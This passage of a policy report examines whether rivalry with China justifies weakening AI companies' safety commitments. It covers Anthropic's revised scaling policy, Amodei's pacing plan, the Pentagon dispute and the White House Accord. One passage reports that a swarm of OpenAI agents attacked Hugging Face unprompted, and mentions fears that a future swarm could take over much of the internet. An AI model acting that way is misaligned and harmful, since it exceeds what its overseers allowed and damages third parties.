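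A promise to delay remains, but only under certain conditions. These concern "highly capable" models, which in practice means models that could bring about two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

| Anthropic's position | What it promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
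| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has or will soon have such a model and can't make that argument | No promise to delay |

Anthropic states the promises in the first two rows, and the last row is inferred from what those promises leave out. A single careless competitor therefore releases Anthropic from its promise to delay, even if the others are careful. The company also says it will try to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is comparable, but won't necessarily delay to do so. Version 3.4, issued in July, kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

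### The reason Anthropic gave

Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". The danger to the world depends on every developer, so a pause by one might not reduce it. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

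In the announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) listed three difficulties:

- Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation. Policy now put competitiveness and economic growth first, and the federal government had made little progress on safety.
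- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic's example was protection against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report had called "currently not possible".

Anthropic came nearest to the rivalry argument in its remark about competitiveness, but there it described the government's priorities without endorsing them. The competitors in the policy are other "relevant" AI developers, wherever they are based. A careless Chinese company could release Anthropic from its promise, but a careless Meta or xAI could too, so Anthropic's reason would still hold if China had no AI industry.

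Anthropic claims that pausing alone could leave everyone else less safe. This also differs somewhat from the domestic-competition argument, which is about the harm a limit does to the company that accepts it. Anthropic's claim is true only if its presence at the frontier does more good than its next model does harm. Outsiders will find this hard to judge, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer.

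Anthropic reported that it had put its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place on its own and "at reasonable costs", which is some evidence that safety limits need not be crippling. It expected trouble with stricter requirements that it had not yet reached.

OpenAI had already made a similar change. Rodriguez recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the company updated its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

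How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One commenter on the post said that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy did bind them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he thought it better to admit this openly than to break them silently.

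### What the Trust had to do with it

Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) propose changes, and Anthropic's board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the company followed the same procedure in February, the trustees could give advice but had no vote. Anthropic did not mention the Trust in its announcement, so the public record does not show whether the trustees supported or opposed the change, or had much to say about it.

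The new policy gave the trustees one power that their shares do not. If Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose, the chief executive must approve the risk report, and the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve it too. People without a financial stake in the company can therefore reject an argument based on what competitors are doing.

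The trustees' approval is close to a real check, but it has two weaknesses. It covers a report on risk, which Anthropic publishes on its own schedule rather than with each new model. It also rests on a policy that the board can amend after consulting the trustees. Even so, Anthropic loosened a limit because of competition and, in the same document, gave an outside body more say over that justification. A company that thought competition ruled out such bodies would have given it less say.

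Before it sold shares later in 2026, Anthropic warned investors about how its governance could affect their returns. The warning would apply just as well if all of Anthropic's competitors were American.

### Amodei's plan to slow down together

In September 2026, Dario Amodei set out a different response to competition in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

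He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
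3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Competition law is one legal obstacle to the second step, because companies that agree to slow down together may be acting as a cartel. According to The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei wants a waiver from competition law. The column also describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

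Amodei's plan also required that a slowdown not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

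Amodei agrees with the rivalry argument that China is in the contest and that it would be dangerous for China to win. But he thinks the government can protect the American lead by keeping chips and model secrets from China, so developers don't have to drop their safeguards to preserve it.

The plan also treats the two kinds of competition separately. An agreement among developers in democracies would keep any of them from getting ahead by being careless. An agreement with China would do the same between countries, and if it fails, the chip controls remain. Outside evaluators make both kinds of agreement easier to trust. They are not a check as defined here, because they can inspect and report but can't overrule anyone.

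In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wanted laws that go further than evaluators. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his outline would let the government block unsafe models and possibly require developers to wait before using a powerful new model to build its successor. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model to improve security and alignment, although the company had stopped promising to accept such delays alone months earlier.

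### From "entente" to pacing

Amodei supported a democratic lead in AI before he supported slowing down. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and restricting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would share the technology's benefits with countries that joined.

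Amodei kept to this position after the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched some American models at lower cost in early 2025. He argued that export controls had become more important because they keep democracies at the forefront. In a paper on the state of competition in 2028, Anthropic likewise urged the government to tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation while the United States still had a lead it could secure.

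Amodei said in an interview with ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were neck and neck at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing, because the technology has so much economic and military value, and nothing would restrain either of them. A country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to be more cautious. Amodei therefore sees caution as part of the lead's purpose, while the rivalry argument treats it as a threat.

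His 2024 proposal called for scaling quickly, and his 2026 plan calls for scaling more slowly. The chip controls are in both.

### Can the United States slow down and stay ahead?

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. That is longer than the American lead, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts at only about six or seven months. If American progress slipped by a year and Chinese progress didn't, China would take the lead. Elliot Leavy quickly drew this conclusion in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), using the rivalry with China as an argument against the plan.

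However, Chinese progress would probably slow if American companies held back new models. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader, because they learn from American models through distillation, published ideas and proven methods. According to the article, limits on computing power would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. The article concludes that the United States does not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate.

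The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. It draws on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the column, Amodei assumes we are in this situation and relies on export controls to stop the sprint. In the model, though, the sprint ends when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. Sharing evidence of danger with Beijing would then do more than chip controls, but the column says Amodei gave the idea one sentence.

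Verification is another difficulty. Amodei cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as a model for limiting how fast AI improves itself. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions a premise that Amodei shares with the rivalry argument, that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated", because Amodei doesn't establish how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks Amodei may be right about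 the threat but doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". The response of the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, gives that doubt some support. It described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### How the industry responded

Other AI leaders quickly agreed in general terms. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier". He also promised to bring similar evaluators into OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto lists Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, among the supporters, but not Mark Zuckerberg. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

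Elon Musk was supportive, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That is a much smaller concession than Amodei asked for, because a company that holds back a finished model gives outsiders time to test it but can keep using it to build the next one.

In July, 1,224 of these companies' employees had asked for something similar in an open letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The employees wrote that "each company—and country" was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They treated competition between companies and between countries as two versions of one problem, and gave both as reasons for an agreement.

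### Whether the plan serves the companies already in front

A slowdown that applies to every company tends to preserve their current ranking, and Anthropic is near the top. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. Critics had already made similar charges before the essay. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, had accused Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win rules that would mainly hurt open models, and that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had accused it of fearmongering to influence regulators. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

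Amodei rejects the charge. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and it accepted outside evaluators before anyone else had to. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes but not always does the right thing when doing so hurts the company. The details of any rules would matter more than anyone's motives. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary burdens, and a rule that did so would be a poor way to keep newcomers out. An agreement among the leading companies on how fast to improve their models, exempt from competition law, would be easier to abuse.

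Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. His objection is therefore an argument for more outside control over AI companies. So is that of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who responded to Amodei's sequel by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

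## How officials and lobbyists in Washington have used rivalry with China

Politicians and lobbyists in Washington have mostly cited China to oppose laws or to ask for military spending and export controls. In the best-known examples since 2018, no politician or lobbyist asked a company to weaken the powers of its board, trust or nonprofit. The closest case came in 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models, but China was not the main reason officials gave.

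### From facial recognition to military budgets

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon began to cite those fears to argue against regulation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Mark Zuckerberg did so in 2018 while testifying to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". He argued that American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors that faced different rules if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

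Zuckerberg cited foreign competition to argue against regulation. He already controlled his company, so he had no internal check to complain about.

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, used the rivalry to ask the government to do more. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it, and many of its members came from the industry. Its 2021 report warned that the United States was underprepared. It recommended more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers. Those ties would make company governance matter more to the military, which has more to lose from a supplier's refusal if it relies on private companies.

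Some of the people giving these warnings were selling to the military. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which had a $249 million Pentagon deal from 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wanted less regulation, and in an essay opposing AI safety rules he called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

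### Studies of industry messaging and congressional hearings

The Transformer article draws on its writer's forthcoming paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. The paper traces how companies used the idea of a race in advertisements, white papers and hearings to support export controls, military partnerships and looser regulation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

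The article uses examples and doesn't count statements, so it shows the range of policies people have defended by citing China, but not how often they did so or whether it changed anyone's vote. It also acknowledges that some of these people were sincerely worried.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages of one to six lines by theme and found that speakers repeatedly made three claims: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building technology that served the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third claim "AI nationalism".

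Industry witnesses raised the rivalry with China, and several senators then took it up. William Dally of the chip designer Nvidia asked senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party, and wanted AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

Another witness, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia AI, warned senators against copying China's "state-driven approach" to regulation. He presented China as an example of too much state control, whereas the rivalry argument usually assumes that Chinese companies face fewer restraints than American ones. Both views favor lighter American rules. They are compatible only if they concern different kinds of restraint, for example if China controls what a model may say about politics but does little to delay its release.

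Leach's method has limits. The paper gives representative quotations without saying how often each idea came up. It counts 16 participants, ten of them industry representatives, in one place but 21 witnesses in another. The hearings also took place while Democrats controlled the Senate, before the second Trump administration.

The quotations about American values and leadership concern legislation, not company structure. At the first of these hearings, Altman described nonprofit control to the subcommittee as a safeguard and Coons raised Chinese AI, but Leach quotes nobody arguing that the nonprofit would help China.

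### The campaign against state AI laws

In 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress made the race with China a central argument for lighter AI regulation and, increasingly, for overriding state AI laws.

| Date | Speaker or document | How foreign rivals came into it | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance, at the AI summit in Paris | A warning against relying on AI from authoritarian regimes | Heavy regulation, especially in Europe |
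| May 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz, at his hearing "Winning the AI Race" | A call to beat China by innovating faster | European-style rules |
| July 2025 | The White House's AI Action Plan | A race for global dominance in AI | Federal rules that hinder AI, and states with burdensome AI laws |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order on state AI laws | A race with adversaries for supremacy | State laws |

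All four targets are laws or regulations. The Action Plan directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money. The December order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. Neither document dealt with who elects an AI company's directors or who can dismiss them.

Trump issued the order after Congress failed to override the states. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July. The race with China evidently did not persuade senators, many of whom wanted to protect their own states' laws.

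Supporters of a single national rule also had reasons unrelated to China. At Cruz's hearing, Altman said it would be difficult to comply with fifty different sets of regulations, which would be just as true if China had no AI companies. He also said that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for the American lead. That reason depends on a foreign competitor, and it is close to an argument against OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. But a government agency that must approve every model could cause far more delay than a committee that steps in only when it sees a problem.

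Vance, too, gave a reason unrelated to China when he suggested in Paris that large companies asking for safety regulation might want it for their own benefit, which is a complaint about competition within the industry. He came closer to the rivalry argument in an interview that May, when he asked what would happen if the United States paused AI development and China did not. A pause would affect companies directly, whoever ordered it, but Vance was discussing national policy, not whether a charity or trustees should be able to hold back one company's model.

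### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A check could also harm the United States by leading a company to refuse government work. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, firmly opposed such refusals in January 2026. In his strategy for military AI, he described a race in which speed wins and told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts. He also said the Pentagon would not use AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

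Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. As Thubron explains in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The talks broke down in February 2026, and Hegseth publicly called Anthropic a supply chain risk.

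The Pentagon formalized this designation in early March. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive the label, which officials usually apply to companies linked to foreign adversaries. Defense contractors had to certify that they were not using Anthropic's models in military work, but other federal agencies could still use the models.

Officials relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in California in August. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found the first designation invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the judge also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national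 security.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the second designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national security work. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

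The appeals court majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but considered them irrelevant, because what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The technology trade association CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

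Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work.

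#### Did officials cite China?

The Pentagon mainly wanted control over its own tools. It did not want a supplier's restrictions to interfere with a lawful operation, and it would have had that concern even if China had no AI industry. When Hegseth and the Pentagon's spokesman celebrated the September ruling, they spoke of national security but did not mention China. When the appeals court earlier refused to suspend the designation, it referred to an active military conflict, which was a more immediate concern than a future AI race.

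China came up at least once in the February dispute, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in an interview that the military had to be prepared for what China was doing. His remark supports a version of the rivalry argument in which the danger is a weaker American military, even if American models stay ahead. But he was talking about the terms of a contract, and he did not ask Anthropic to change who elects its directors.

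Anthropic's supporters also used competition for AI leadership in court, but to the opposite effect. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials asked the court to rehear the case, claiming that Anthropic's position strengthened the government's global edge in AI (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). In November, a Trump-aligned think tank took the Pentagon's side, pointing to Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

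#### Was a governance check responsible?

Nothing in the dispute shows that the Long-Term Benefit Trust caused the refusal. Amodei, a manager, publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms. The trustees might have influenced how much the board supported him, but there is no sign that he or the board would have accepted the terms without the Trust.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's public attack on Anthropic, and said it had kept similar limits. It took the work even though its safety committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trustees. The two companies' managers, and the terms each was offered, probably explain more of the difference than their governance does.

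Removing the Trust would also have done little to satisfy the appeals court. Under the majority's reasoning, a supplier can be a risk because it builds restrictions into a model, whatever its motive. A company under one founder's complete control could be a risk for the same reason. If the government wants military tools, it can specify the terms it needs and buy from a company that accepts them.

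The dispute does show that a company's refusal can deprive the military of a product it wants. The loss is greatest when no other supplier has an equally good model. But the Pentagon added to the loss by barring contractors from using Claude in any military work, including uses Anthropic did not object to. This makes it hard to tell how much of the loss came from the company's limits and how much from the government's response.

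### Trump's rejection of a slowdown

While the appeals court was considering the Anthropic case, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Trump answered the next day, 13 September. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins".

Trump went further on social media the next day, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He claimed that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centers, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) describes the posts as a response to technology leaders who wanted more government oversight.

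Trump's claim about winning is a very broad version of the rivalry argument, because it would count against anything that slowed American AI, including a company's safety committee. But he did not mention any such committee. He rejected new restrictions while claiming that he could already restrain the companies, writing that the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

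Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. His objection to legislation leaves room for checks inside companies, and his approach would depend on companies having some way to make their managers act on safety.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. He said he would support a responsible decision to do so, but that they should stop pretending to need anyone's permission. He also suggested that they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks evidently did not think that rivalry with China made every delay by an American company unacceptable, though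 he could still object to a charity or trust forcing managers to slow down.

Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked for the government's help with international coordination. On his account, American companies could slow down despite competing with each other, but they needed governments to deal with foreign competitors.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

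On 29 September, 15 days after Trump's posts, he and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amodei signed for Anthropic only four days after his company had lost to the Pentagon in court. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

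1. Internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking.
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

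Only the fourth layer could amount to a check as defined here. Independent directors are not managers, and they could overrule managers who wanted to ignore a problem. The text makes the committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes problems, but it does not expressly give the committee the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's safety committee has. It also does not change how directors are elected, so at Meta, Zuckerberg's votes would still decide who sits on the board that supplies the committee's members.

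The outside auditors, like the evaluators in Amodei's plan, can only report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint a common auditor or require a single testing method. Each company can choose its own, which avoids a licensing system but makes it easier to pick a lenient auditor.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and favoured self-policing, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The government may have some leverage even before then, as Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies for breaking their public promises. That would let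 the commission act against a company that misled the public, but it would not give the board committee a veto.

#### What the Accord means for the rivalry argument

Trump's signature makes it harder to claim he believes that all oversight of AI companies helps China. He asked American companies to accept auditors and board committees without first getting Chinese companies to do the same. If such oversight seriously handicapped American developers, his request would have handicapped most of the leading ones at once.

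The administration also continued to treat American leadership as its goal. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and ensure that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports. The force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

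Officials may have accepted the Accord because they did not expect it to slow anyone down. It also gave Trump an answer to voters' worries before the November elections, when AP described AI as a political liability for him. Someone can consistently support a committee that receives reports and think that a committee with a veto would make the United States lose its lead. The companies' signatures are not strong evidence that oversight places little burden on them, because they can weaken their controls later if the burden grows.

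The Accord is therefore a counterexample, at least in the administration's judgement, to the claim that oversight and national advantage always conflict. But it is not evidence of how much a stronger check would reduce that advantage. That would become clear only if a committee or auditor found a serious problem in a model the company wanted to release, and the company accepted the delay.

The companies had not reached that point by early December. On 3 December, administration officials met representatives of the signatories to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" for their board committees to meet by then to review compliance.

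## Whether China is racing, and how far behind it is

Premise 1 of the rivalry argument claims that China is pursuing the same goal as the American companies and that it is close enough behind for a delay to matter. Specialists dispute the first claim. The second has better evidence, though 2026 estimates of the gap range from about four months to about eight and don't all measure the same thing.

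### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough to reach it. The country's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a large state project to build it.

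According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, China's leaders mainly wanted AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports. When models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek caught up with Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting the use of AI more strongly. The Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* reports that the government's "AI Plus" initiative aims for AI to reach 70% of the economy by 2027, and contrasts this with the American focus on AGI and next-generation models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that Chinese companies have a similar focus, competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China is running multiple AI races*.

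Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think a race to AGI is under way, but they say American companies are running it against one another and using the prospect of Chinese AGI as a justification. If they are right, much of the pressure to hurry would remain even if China had no AI industry, and the domestic-competition argument would describe that pressure better.

A more recent paper supports their view of Beijing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) had already denied that a race to AGI was under way, so the judgement is not entirely new.

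Public plans and advisers' opinions are reasonable evidence of a government's priorities, but they could miss a secret programme. They can also go out of date quickly if the leaders change their minds.

### The case that it is

In the 2017 plan that first alarmed Washington, China's State Council wrote of building "China's first-mover advantage" in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, quoted the phrase in a talk about races. However, the plan covered AI in general and came out five years before ChatGPT. A government can try to lead in AI by using it in factories and hospitals without trying to build AGI.

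Some Chinese companies have been more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, both want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. The state also helps developers, for instance by increasing the supply of computing power and data. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) goes further and claims that Chinese developers have been closing the gap at the Communist Party's behest.

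In 2026 Chinese officials publicly rejected the idea of a race. After Amodei called for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in the state-run Global Times. This denial is weak evidence of China's intentions, because Beijing would benefit from making it whether or not it was racing. Less than a month later, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in China Daily, another state newspaper, reported that the gap had fallen to a record low, which suggests that some in Beijing are measuring China's progress against America's.

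The two sides are partly talking about different things, one about China's government and the other about its companies. Sceptics point out that the Chinese government has no project to build AGI, but neither does the American government. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, which suggests that no such program existed at the time. American companies are doing the work, so the fair comparison is with Chinese companies, several of which have the same goal.

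Chinese AI companies have much less private money than American ones. American private investors spent $258.9 billion on AI in 2025 and Chinese investors $12.4 billion, according to Stanford figures that Wilkins reports in Futurism. These figures leave out government money, which matters more in China. With such a large gap in private funding, the Chinese government's priorities could decide whether companies such as DeepSeek can afford to pursue AGI at the frontier.

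Those priorities may also depend on what the United States does. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race could start one. If each government takes the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent, it will invest more itself, which will seem to confirm the other's fears. Even if China is not racing now, it may start because the US government is convinced that it already has.

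### Measuring the gap

What Chinese developers can build matters more to the rivalry argument than why they build it. A company that developed AGI would have the same capability even if its goal had been to sell factory software.

The most detailed public tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested both models' cyberattack skills. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers don't release the trained parameters. Bloomberg Intelligence compares test performance, as reported in ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

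| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best publicly released American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with the earlier American models it performs like | About 6 months overall and 4 months on cyber tasks, counting between release dates |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models with the best closed models | About 4 months |
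| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models with the best closed models, on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Chinese with American models, by performance | 6% |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Top Chinese with top American models, by performance | About 3% |

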